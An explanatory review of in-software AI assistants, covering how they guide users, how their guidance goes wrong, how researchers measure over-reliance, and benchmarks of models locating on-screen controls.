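# AI assistants inside software interfaces: user trust, over-reliance and misleading guidance

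## How assistants inside software guide users, and how the guidance goes wrong

An in-interface assistant is an AI helper that works inside, or on top of, a program a person is already using, such as a spreadsheet, a drawing tool or a computer's settings window. The person asks a question in ordinary words ("how do I add a footer?"), and the assistant replies with instructions, marks a place on the screen, or does the job itself. Most of these assistants use a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and writes fluent answers word by word.

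Help inside software is much older than these models. People first wrote manuals, then searchable help pages, then guided tours, in which a series of pop-up boxes leads the user from one button to the next. *DashGuide* (2025), which deals with tours of data dashboards, calls writing tours a challenging task and uses a language model to draft each step, after which a human author can revise it. With an in-interface assistant, there is no human author. The assistant writes the steps on the spot for a single question, and nobody who knows the program reads them before the user does. Some of those steps will be wrong, and the user is often the person least able to tell.

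### Four forms of help

The most familiar form is the side panel, a chat window beside the program where the user reads instructions before carrying them out in the program itself. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, built such a panel, GuidedCopilot, for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. Its answers combine written steps with pictures of the relevant buttons, and it can run trivial steps, such as applying a sort, when the user asks. Even with the pictures, some users struggled to match what they saw in the chat to the real buttons.

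An overlay removes that difficulty by drawing the guidance over the program's own screen. Copilot Vision with Highlights, part of Microsoft's assistant for Windows, works this way. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a version for testers in May. In that version, the user shares one browser or program window and asks "show me how", and Copilot highlights where to click. Microsoft suggested trying it on the night-light setting or on adding text to a video. *Copilot Vision on Windows with Highlights now available in US* (2025) announced the American release for Windows 10 and 11 a month later.

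When Microsoft added typed sessions to Vision in October 2025, it left out highlights, according to a later post with the same title, Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). As of early December 2026, Microsoft's support page lists Vision as available only during voice conversations, and only to people with a paid Microsoft 365 plan or a Copilot licence at work. The page also describes the overlay more cautiously than Microsoft did at launch, stating that Copilot "might highlight parts of the screen" and will not click, type or scroll. A user who asks for help may therefore get a highlight, or may get only spoken directions and have to find the button alone.

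*Copilot Vision* (Andrews, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, claims that highlighting the exact control to use "eliminates guesswork". Its example walks the user through a first PivotTable (a summary table that a spreadsheet builds from raw data), with highlights on each menu. These highlights are a real advantage over a side panel, provided they mark the right control.

A third form adds new controls or tooltips to the page itself. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes an assistant that writes a small script to add elements to a live web page. Some are tooltips that explain what an unfamiliar symbol means or why nothing happens when the user clicks it. Others are working controls that the page never had, such as a search box at the top of a long drop-down list. *A Contextual Help Browser Extension to Assist Digital Illiterate Internet Users* (Koutsiaris, 2026) describes a simpler tool,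 a browser add-on that shows a definition when the reader hovers over a technical abbreviation. Inserted help can look like part of the program, so a user may not realise that a model, not the program's maker, wrote it.

In agent mode, the assistant operates the program itself. Microsoft added a feature called Autopilot to its Copilot app in September 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, reports that it brings such abilities to the company's main AI app, and Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, describes it as an always-on agent that Microsoft bills by usage. Designers can slow an agent down so that the user sees what it is about to do. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) proposes, for control-room software, that the assistant state how it has understood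 a request, highlight the intended action on the screen, and act only after the user confirms. Unlike the highlight in an overlay, which shows the user what to do, this one previews the agent's own action.

### From a question to an instruction

Most assistants guide users through the same six steps: they capture the state of the program, interpret the request, retrieve documentation, write the instruction, locate the control, and present the result. Any step can fail, and a mistake in an early step usually carries through the later ones without being flagged. For example, an assistant that misreads the request may then give correct directions for the wrong task.

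An assistant can capture what is happening in a program from a picture of the screen or from the program's own internal description of itself. Copilot Vision uses a picture, which shows only what is visible at that moment and so misses a closed menu or a second worksheet. Microsoft advises users to keep the relevant content in view and not to switch windows too quickly, which suggests that the assistant can miss content when they do. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) presents Meta Chat, a prototype built for a chat program that uses the internal description instead. It gives the model a catalogue of the program's features and the current value of every setting, so the assistant doesn't have to guess these from an image. The internal description can also have gaps. For example, Meta Chat prepares summaries of old conversations in the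 background, and these can be missing or out of date.

To interpret a request, an assistant has to turn loose wording into a task. New users often don't know the program's name for what they want, so keyword searches fail, a difficulty researchers call the vocabulary problem. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024) points out that language models handle loose wording far better. But a loose request leaves more for the model to fill in. Khurana and colleagues built a fully automatic assistant, AutoCopilot, to compare with GuidedCopilot. AutoCopilot's model identifies the action the user wants and details such as a column and a threshold, then matches them to a ready-made function. When asked to sort some data and then colour the cells that met a condition, it could apply the colour to the wrong cells and fill the whole sheet. GuidedCopilot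 reduces this risk by letting the user correct the extracted details before anything runs.

Many assistants then look for relevant documentation, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. SoftAIBot, the assistant in a 2024 study by Khurana and colleagues, split the software's documentation into chunks and converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. It converted the user's question in the same way, found the chunks whose numbers were closest, and sent their text to the model along with the question. The closest chunk may still not fit the question, because it may describe an older version of the program or a feature with a similar name. GuidedCopilot also searched the web when the documentation didn't have enough information, which helps with new features but brings in forum answers that may be years old.

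Next the model writes the steps. It may hallucinate, or produce a fluent but false statement, such as an instruction to use a menu item that does not exist. Giving the model retrieved documentation makes this less likely, and an explicit prohibition may also help. Meta Chat's hidden instructions, for example, forbid the model to invent conversations, topics or setting values. Neither measure guarantees a true answer, and users cannot tell from the wording whether a step is false.

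An overlay or an agent must also find the control on the screen, a task researchers call GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 93 to 96% on one common test. It also shows that some of the remaining misses are harmless, since clicking a checkbox's label does the same thing as clicking the box. Where the other misses land matters to a person following a highlight. In *ConClick* (2026), roughly 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element of the interface rather than empty background. *Seg2Click* (2026) shows a model's selection spilling over onto the neighbouring layer control, alignment button or colour swatch. Meta Chat does not have to search the screen, because each step of its guided tours is tied in advance to a real control, but it can still start the wrong tour.

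Guidance can be out of date by the time it appears. In Koutsiaris's add-on, AI-written definitions took about 16 seconds on average to appear, compared with 2 seconds for those from a stored dictionary. That delay is tolerable for a definition, but a highlight that arrives 16 seconds late may point to a button that has moved or a window the user has closed. Meta Chat's tours deal with a related problem by waiting for the user to complete each action before showing the next.

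### Three kinds of error

The failures at these six steps reach the user as three kinds of error. An invented control is a button or menu item that the assistant names but the program lacks. A wrong control is a real button or setting that the assistant points to but that does not do what the user wants. A wrong explanation misstates what a control does or what has just happened.

An invented control is the easiest error to notice, because the user looks for the menu item and can't find it. The search takes time, though, and a newcomer may conclude that the item exists and they have overlooked it. Overlays that highlight controls can hide the error. If the model writes an instruction that mentions a non-existent button, and the designers have not allowed the locating step to report that it found nothing, the highlight will probably land on a real element nearby. The user is then shown the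 wrong control and can no longer detect the mistake by noticing that the button is missing.

Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. When AutoCopilot coloured an entire sheet, anyone could see the error, but a wrong choice in a privacy menu may change nothing on the screen.

Wrong explanations are the hardest errors to notice because the program gives no sign that anything is wrong. For example, an assistant might tell someone that hiding a column removes it from a file they are about to send to a client. The column disappears from view, so the explanation seems correct, but the data is still in the file and the client can unhide it with two clicks.

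### A sort that scrambles the rows

A beginner has a short list of customers and the amounts they owe. The beginner wants the smallest debt at the top and asks the assistant how to sort by the second column. The assistant says to select only that column and then choose Sort, smallest to largest.

| Customer | Owes, before | Owes, after sorting that column alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 310 | 45 |
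| Baker | 45 | 120 |
| Chen | 120 | 310 |

The sort moved the amounts but not the names. Abbott, who owed 310, now appears to owe 45, and Chen appears to owe more than twice the real amount. Sorting both columns together by amount would have given the correct result: Baker 45, Chen 120, Abbott 310.

The program shows no error, because sorting a single column is a legitimate operation and it was done correctly. The result also looks right, because the numbers now run from smallest to largest, as the beginner asked. A total at the foot of the column would not reveal the mistake, since it is 475 both before and after the sort. Some programs check first. Desktop Excel usually asks whether to extend the sort to the neighbouring columns, but a beginner who has just read "that column alone" has a reason to say no. Undo repairs the damage if the beginner notices in time, but a week later they would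 need an older copy of the file.

This is a wrong control, because the command exists but, with that selection, does something the user didn't want. If the assistant adds that each amount will stay with its customer, it also gives a wrong explanation, and the user has no reason left to check. How much the beginner sees depends on the form of help. With a side panel, they select the column by hand and might wonder about the other one. An overlay would highlight the column heading and then the Sort command, both of which exist and seem plausible. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* mentions a sorting button, inserted into a table's header, that reduces several menu steps to one click; a faulty button of this kind would hide the selection entirely. In agent mode, the beginner sees only the sorted column at the end.

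### Trust, reliance and the newcomer's position

Whether bad advice does harm depends on what the user does with it. Trust is a user's attitude towards the assistant, while reliance is acting on its output. Users can rely on an assistant they don't trust much, perhaps because a deadline is near and they have no better idea. Over-reliance means following the assistant's output when it is wrong, as the beginner does with the sort. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, which a user may do because last week's advice failed. Appropriate reliance means following right output and rejecting wrong output, so a user who accepts everything does not achieve it, however good the assistant is on average.

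Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. A beginner shows it if they remember that Abbott owed a large sum, see 45 on the screen, and decide that the assistant must know best. But people can over-rely on an assistant without this bias. A beginner who never knew what Abbott owed follows the advice because they have no other evidence to weigh against it. Urging people to think harder can therefore help only those who have other evidence to consider.

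Users of unfamiliar software are often in this second position. To check an instruction before following it, they would need to know that the control exists and what it does. To check it afterwards, they would need to know what the correct result looks like. They asked the assistant because they didn't know these things. In the SoftAIBot study, 16 people without AI expertise used assistants built on GPT-4 for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. Participants often followed wrong steps exactly, without noticing the mistakes. SoftAIBot gave more accurate help than a plain chatbot, but participants could not tell the difference. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to how often today's assistants err. The finding that participants missed mistakes is harder to dismiss, because using a better model does not make people more familiar with the software.

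*LitterBox+* (2025), an add-on that explains faults in children's Scratch programs, shows a prominent warning wherever AI-written text appears. The paper justifies the warning by saying that learners often cannot tell misleading explanations from helpful ones, but it does not test this claim.

A newcomer also has to understand both the program and the assistant at once. When a step does not work, they may have clicked in the wrong place, the program may differ from the version in the documentation, or the advice may have been false, and the newcomer cannot tell which. Knowledge of the work can make up for some of this. A bookkeeper on her first day with a new spreadsheet program may know nothing about its sort command, but she knows roughly what Abbott owes, so a balance of 45 beside that name will look wrong to her.

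## Theory: how reliance is measured and when users check advice

A bookkeeper who spots a wrong balance and a beginner who misses it may trust the assistant equally. To compare how well they use it, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong and what each person did with it.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

Advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 steps, of which 80 are right. She follows 76 of the right steps and 14 of the wrong ones.

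| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the probability that she follows a step, given that the step is wrong. The under-reliance rate is the probability that she rejects a step, given that it is right:

- P(follows | wrong) = 14/20 = 70%
- P(rejects | right) = 4/80 = 5%

The over-reliance rate is easily confused with the share of followed steps that were wrong, which is 14 out of 90, or about 16%. That share falls whenever the assistant improves, even if the user becomes no more careful. If 95 of the 100 steps were right and she behaved as before, she would follow three or four wrong steps instead of 14, but her over-reliance rate would still be 70%.

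She made the right choice on 82 steps, following right advice on 76 and rejecting wrong advice on six. If she had followed all the advice, she would have been right on 80, so her ten rejections gained her only two steps. An overall score like this also may not show where an improvement comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

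In an experiment with only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one, but a software user who rightly refuses a step the assistant suggests still has to find another way to do the job.

### What the user would have done alone

The table does not show whether the advice changed anything. If the user would have chosen the same command anyway, following the assistant is no sign that she can judge its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for two answers, one before the advice and one after. They then set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, and calculate two rates from the rest:

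- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the user above had written down her own choice before each step. On the 80 steps where the assistant was right, her first choice was right on 60. She was wrong on the other 20 and switched to the assistant's answer on 16, so her RAIR is 80%. On the 20 steps where the assistant was wrong, her first choice was right on eight, and she kept it on six, so her RSR is 75%. She looks fairly careful by these measures, although her over-reliance rate was 70%. The difference arises because she followed wrong advice on 14 steps, but her own first choice was also wrong on 12 of them, and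 RSR excludes those 12.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was right half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so participants were too reluctant to change their minds. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR barely changed. The two rates can also move in opposite directions, in which case a single score would combine a gain with a loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

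Asking participants for a first answer has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 did this. Twenty of the studies also recruited lay people or crowd workers, but lay people can form their own opinion on some subjects, such as a hotel review.

A newcomer who doesn't know where a command is has no first answer to give. RSR counts only cases in which the first answer was right, so for her it is zero divided by zero. If the researcher counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, RAIR becomes 76/80, or 95%, which is the same figure as in the top row of the table. A newcomer who obeyed every instruction would score 100%. Making her guess hardly helps, because in a program with dozens of commands she will nearly always guess wrong, and a lucky guess will count as knowledge.

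### Following too often, or at the wrong moments

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of over-reliance combines two separate problems. A person may follow the AI too often overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. The paper defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

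Their method compares four scores. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case. The third is what an ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and the fourth is the real person's score. The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining human and AI could add, and Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of this gap.

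For example, suppose a user and an assistant disagree 20 times. The assistant is right 12 times and the user eight times, and an ideal decision-maker could tell which was which. The baseline is 12 and the benchmark is 20, so there are eight points to gain. The user follows the assistant 14 times, and the assistant is right on ten of those. She keeps her own answer six times and is right on four, so she scores 14. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the assistant 14 times would take all 12 correct answers and two wrong ones, be right on the other six, and score 18.

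- Reliance loss: (20 − 18)/8 = 25%
- Discrimination loss: (18 − 14)/8 = 50%

The user lost two right answers by following the assistant's advice too often and four by following it at the wrong moments. Telling her to be more sceptical addresses only the two lost by following too often.

Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In a second reanalysis, of predictions about re-arrest, people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, as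 the two-answer procedure does, therefore changes the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

This method also requires that the person can make her own prediction, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. A newcomer can't disagree with an assistant about the location of a menu item she has never heard of. Her alternatives to following the advice are to search the help pages, ask a colleague or give up. Studies of unfamiliar software therefore have to use the plain table, which requires only that the researcher know which steps were wrong. The table would be much more informative with a record of what the user looked at before acting.

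### When checking is worth the effort

These measures describe what users do without explaining it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice, if not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain by getting it right. They give no formula for checking, but a simple version would be that a user checks when

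cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss if the error goes through.

The chance here is the user's own estimate, which may be far from the truth. The formula also assumes that a check will find the error. If checks find only some errors, the right-hand side must be multiplied by the share they find, which may be close to zero for a newcomer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the account predicts. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall. The highlights reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where checking without them was laborious,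 but made no difference on easy ones. The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

The second study compared highlights with written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right"). People over-relied less with the highlights, but written directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with a suggestion that had no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants gave up more pay to have explanations on harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions.

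The highlights in the maze study displayed the AI's evidence, and anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. A highlight on a Sort button shows where to click but not whether sorting is the right thing to do, so it makes the advice easier to follow without making it easier to check. The researchers also chose mazes partly because they need no specialist knowledge, whereas checking advice about a program may require knowledge that newcomers lack. The maze results therefore don't establish that an overlay is safer than a side panel.

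Suppose a beginner who is told to sort one column of a customer list thinks there is a 5% chance that the instruction is wrong, and that repairing a scrambled list would take her an hour. Her expected loss is three minutes. She could check in less than half a minute by noting what one customer owes before the sort and looking again afterwards. Checking is therefore worthwhile if she already knows that sorting one column can separate customers from their debts. If learning that would take ten minutes, she can expect to lose less time by following the advice unchecked.

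Timing also affects whether checking is worthwhile, because a mistake causes a much larger loss once the invoices have gone out. Designers can also make it less convenient to accept advice without thinking, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forced pauses.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Across the six questions, 82 participants consulted sources other than AI every time and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether they checked. This looks more like habit than a fresh calculation for each answer. People who trusted chatbots more were also less likely to check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking a chatbot is a routine that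 does not depend on trust. The experiment supports the idea that checking is routine, but not that it is independent of trust.

The result is less damaging to the cost-benefit account than it first appears, because every question carried the same ten-pence reward and the same search button, so stakes and effort hardly varied within a person. People also cannot respond to an error they have not yet discovered. They could judge how hard a question seemed for a chatbot, and they were more likely to open ordinary web pages when it seemed harder. A habit may itself be a cost-benefit decision that someone made long ago and no longer revisits. More worryingly for users, opening more of those pages did not predict more accurate answers.

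### Errors over several steps

Software tasks usually take several steps, so small error rates add up. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 60% for ten steps and about 36% for twenty. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance for ten steps rises to about 90%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because several steps may fail together if the assistant is working from documentation for the wrong version. For the same average reliability, clustered errors affect fewer runs, so more runs are error-free. If the ten steps always succeed or fail together, 95% of runs have no errors and the other 5% fail at every step.

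It also matters whether the user can see the failure. If the assistant names a control that doesn't exist, she normally has to stop, and she can ask again. If she notices half of all errors at once and always recovers from those, only 2.5% of steps go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of a correct result after ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. If she notices four errors in five, it rises to 90%, the same as if the assistant made one-fifth as many errors.

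A silent error can spoil the steps that follow it. After the bad sort, the beginner might make a chart and copy the three largest debts into a letter. Both results will be wrong even if she follows the instructions perfectly. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of error, a run contains half a wrong step on average. If the first silent error also ruins every later step, the average rises to about 2.4. The chance of a perfect run is about 60% in both cases, but failed runs contain nearly five times as many wrong steps on average when errors carry forward.

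For agents that carry out many steps themselves, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm the work. Frequent checks take time, while rare ones leave more to redo after an error. The model counts only time, but the paper notes that other losses, such as a deleted file or an email to the wrong person, can matter more. Scheduled checks suit work that users can redo, but they have to check an action they cannot undo before the assistant takes it, even if the assistant has made no errors so far.

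### The older theory of trust in automation

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. They also described abuse, in which designers automate a task without proper regard for the people who must work with the result. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, still treats misuse and disuse as the two forms of inappropriate reliance.

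According to Schemmer and colleagues' summary, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust influences reliance without fully determining it. Trust should also be calibrated, that is, it should match what the machine can do. Trust beyond the machine's ability is over-trust and leads to misuse, while too little trust leads to disuse.

How much people rely on an assistant depends a good deal on how much they trust it. A user will follow more of its steps after reading that it is nearly always right, and fewer if it has recently misled them. But trust does not fully determine reliance. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person can trust an adviser in general and still decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

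Calibrated trust is much less help in deciding which steps to follow. Suppose a user correctly believes that the assistant is right 80% of the time. If the wrong steps look just like the right ones, her best policy is to follow them all, and she will make 20 mistakes in every 100 steps. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when errors have no pattern and nobody can detect them, a person does best by always following whichever is better on average, the human or the AI. The same applies to a newcomer when only an expert would recognise the pattern. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with more trust in chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was right and less accurately when it was wrong, because their trust made them agree with it more in both cases.

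The theory also relies on experience to correct trust over time, which happens only if people find out when they were misled. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this with users who can work alone, accept an answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and otherwise receive a noisier signal that is biased towards optimism. The model assumes this without human data, but the assumption fits silent errors in software well. The beginner with the scrambled list, for example, sees the amounts in the order she wanted, counts the advice as a success, and has a little less reason to check the next step.

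## Tests of models: how often they pick the wrong control or guess

Researchers have a standard test of how well a model finds controls on a screen. They give the model a screenshot and an instruction, and it returns a point. The makers of the test have already drawn a box around the right control, known as the target. A point outside the box counts as a miss, and the model's accuracy is the share of its points that fall inside.

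The test measures whether an assistant finds the control that an instruction calls for, but not whether the instruction is right. If an assistant tells a beginner to sort one column alone and then highlights the Sort command, it gets full marks even though that step scrambles the list. Researchers need experts to rate whether the written steps are right.

Accuracy also counts all misses equally. *ConClick* gives the example of an invoice screen with two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". A model that should open the details might click "Pay now" and start an unwanted payment, or it might click an empty part of the window, which probably does nothing. The difference matters for an overlay too, because users can see that a highlight on empty space is a fault but may take one on "Pay now" as advice.

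### Where the misses land

*ConClick* (October 2026) examines where wrong clicks land. The researchers ran ten models on 16,164 test items from five datasets, for a total of 161,640 predictions. All ten are open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A separate program outlined the buttons, fields and icons on each screenshot so that the researchers could sort misses into clicks on another element and clicks on the background.

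Averaged over the ten models, 74% to 88% of misses hit another element, but the figure ranged from 64% to 95% for single models on single datasets. Random clicks would have hit a wrong element only 23% to 39% of the time, so crowded screens don't explain these figures. Two reviewers checked 100 supposed misses and confirmed 92. Another AI model checked a sample of 500 clicks on wrong elements and judged that in 94% of cases the marked target was the only element that fitted the instruction, so a few "misses" were probably bad labels or second correct answers.

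When a model clicks the wrong control, the right one is often not next to it. The researchers drew a box around each target, three times the target's width and height. For every model on every dataset, the most common kind of miss was a click on an element outside that box. If the target is a small icon, that click may still land in the same toolbar, but a user can't count on finding the right button beside the highlighted one.

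Different models also tend to make the same mistake. On 55% to 79% of the items that at least two models got wrong, two or more chose the same wrong element. On 13% to 28% of the items that at least five got wrong, five or more chose the same wrong element. A user who doubts one assistant and asks another may therefore get the same wrong button again and take the agreement as confirmation.

Some examples in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) suggest how such mistakes arise. A model that had to click the "First Name" text box clicked the "First Name" label above it, apparently because the text matched. A person following that highlight would probably still type in the right box. Another model was told to click the button above a date. Its reasoning included the claim that a heart-shaped button would save the activity to the user's favourites, which the instruction had not mentioned. An assistant that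 passed on this reasoning would give the user a wrong explanation along with the highlight.

### Training a model to tell similar controls apart

Ordinary training shows a model the right place to click but not the wrong place it is likely to choose. *ConClick* adds these likely errors to the training data. It ran two models over a large training set and looked for items where both picked the same wrong element. After a check that the original labels were correct, this produced 4,292 pairs, each containing the correct element and the wrong one both models had picked. *ConClick* then added 4,292 ordinary examples.

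During training, each region of the screen gets a score, S, based on how much weight the model's attention gives to it. One part of the training penalty compares the two controls directly:

penalty = log(1 + exp(0.3 + S(wrong) − S(right)))

If the wrong control, "Pay now", scores 1.5 and the right one, "Review details", scores 1.0, the penalty is about 1.17. If training lowers "Pay now" to 1.0 and raises "Review details" to 2.0, the penalty falls to 0.40. The penalty includes a margin of 0.3, which keeps pushing the model to score the right control clearly higher than the wrong one. A second part of the penalty ranks the target against several wrong regions at once.

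The researchers also added a second check, called ReClick, that runs when the model is in use. The model chooses a point on the screenshot, then examines three enlarged parts of the screenshot and chooses again in each. ReClick keeps the point that the other views support best and that lies closest to the other candidates.

Both methods started from Qwen3-VL-8B and were tested on ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard test that, according to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro Leaderboard*, has 1,581 instructions for 23 professional programs. The last column shows the remainder after the other two columns.

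| Version | Hit the target | Hit another element | Hit the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.71% | 33.84% | 11.45% |
| With ConClick training | 66.03% | 30.30% | 3.67% |
| With ReClick as well | 72.36% | 25.87% | 1.77% |

Part of the first gain came from more training alone. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples, without any comparison between controls, raised accuracy to 59.90%.

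Users benefit less than the rise in accuracy suggests. Accuracy rose by almost 18 percentage points, but clicks on wrong elements fell by only eight. The rest of the gain came from fewer clicks on the background, a less dangerous kind of miss. The share of misses that landed on another element, which a user could press, therefore rose from about 75% in the original model to about 94% in the final version.

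A more accurate model can also hit the wrong element more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (55% against 50%) but hit wrong elements more often (38% against 33%). *ConClick* recommends that developers report wrong-element hits alongside accuracy.

### Leading models on the same test

The best commercial models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, lists these scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, all without extra tools:

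- GPT-6 Astra: 92.7%
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: 87.3%, from a version with fewer safeguards
- GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model: 76.9%

A score of 92.7% leaves about 115 misses in 1,581 instructions. OpenAI doesn't report where those clicks landed. If they followed the same pattern as the small models' misses, between 85 and 100 of them would have hit another control, though this is a guess. The rate should be lower in a simple settings window than in the dense professional programs in this test. Still, we shouldn't assume that the remaining errors are mostly harmless near misses.

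Scores also depend on how the developer ran the test. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide from the makers of a competing model, complains that the major labs rarely disclose the image resolution, the prompt or whether the model could zoom in. Such details can matter a great deal; ReClick's second look, for example, added more than six points without further training. OpenAI does say that it reports the highest score across effort settings, and that the models in its products may behave slightly differently. An assistant that has to show a highlight quickly may not have time to use the setting that scored best.

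An agent's success depends on the program's interface as well as the model. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of interfaces that did the same jobs with different designs. In one baseline version, the agent had to drag an image to rotate it, while the revised version had explicit rotation controls. Other revisions made the program's current state easier to see, gave clear ways to go back, and added step-by-step documentation. With all the revisions together, the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3-VL rose from 13% to 59%, and two other agents improved by about 40 points. Liu and colleagues wrote tasks that depended on the parts they had changed, so these gains are larger than a redesign would bring across a whole program. Still, they mean that an assistant's score in one program is a poor guide to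 its reliability in another, particularly one full of unlabelled icons.

### When the control does not exist

Every item in the *ConClick* analysis had a target on the screen, so a model could do well without being able to report that a control is missing. This is a serious gap for software guidance, because an assistant that has invented a menu item will then search for it.

A few tests include impossible instructions. OSWorld-G, one of the five datasets, has some, but *ConClick* left them out. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) used 54 of them alongside 510 ordinary items. Before its system tries to locate anything, a model judges whether the screen contains a suitable place to carry out the instruction, and answers yes or no with reasons. The paper measures how often the model refuses the impossible items and how often it wrongly refuses the possible ones. The second measure is needed because a model that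 refused everything would score 100% on the first.

The first score is rough because it is based on only 54 impossible items. If a model refused half of them, its score would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

False refusals, in which an assistant reports a real control as missing, deserve at least as much attention as failures to notice a missing one, because most requests in ordinary use probably concern controls that exist. Suppose an assistant catches 80% of missing controls and wrongly reports 5% of real ones as missing. In 1,000 requests, 20 of them for a control that doesn't exist, it would correctly report 16 controls as missing and wrongly report 49. About three in four of these reports would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

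*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) creates harder cases by taking a real screenshot and changing the instruction until it no longer fits. For example, the instruction may mention a blue button when the one on screen is red, or a product under 500 dollars when the shop's only product is 842.03 dollars. The right response is to stop. These cases are closer to a real assistant's mistakes than cases where the requested item is wholly absent, because the screen has a control that almost fits.

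Designers can give a model a way to stop instead of guessing. In *LookAgain* (2026), the model marks an element with one tool and confirms the result with another, which has a "failed" option for instructions that don't apply and a field for feedback on what went wrong. An in-interface assistant could pass that feedback to the user ("this version has no such menu") instead of highlighting the closest match. A high score on ScreenSpot-Pro does not show that a model would use this option when it should. OpenAI's table of results for GPT-6 Astra has no score for screens that lack the requested control.

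*HalluClear* (2026) uses other AI models as judges to find invented controls in longer answers, where there is no single box to check against. It first tests candidate judges on cases built from fixed rules and human labels, then uses only the reliable ones to assess the agents. This is a sensible precaution, since a judge that can't read the screen will miss the same errors as the agent.

### Guessing at facts

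Part of the problem is that models tend to guess when they lack the answer, whatever the subject. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed on the questions it did not answer correctly.

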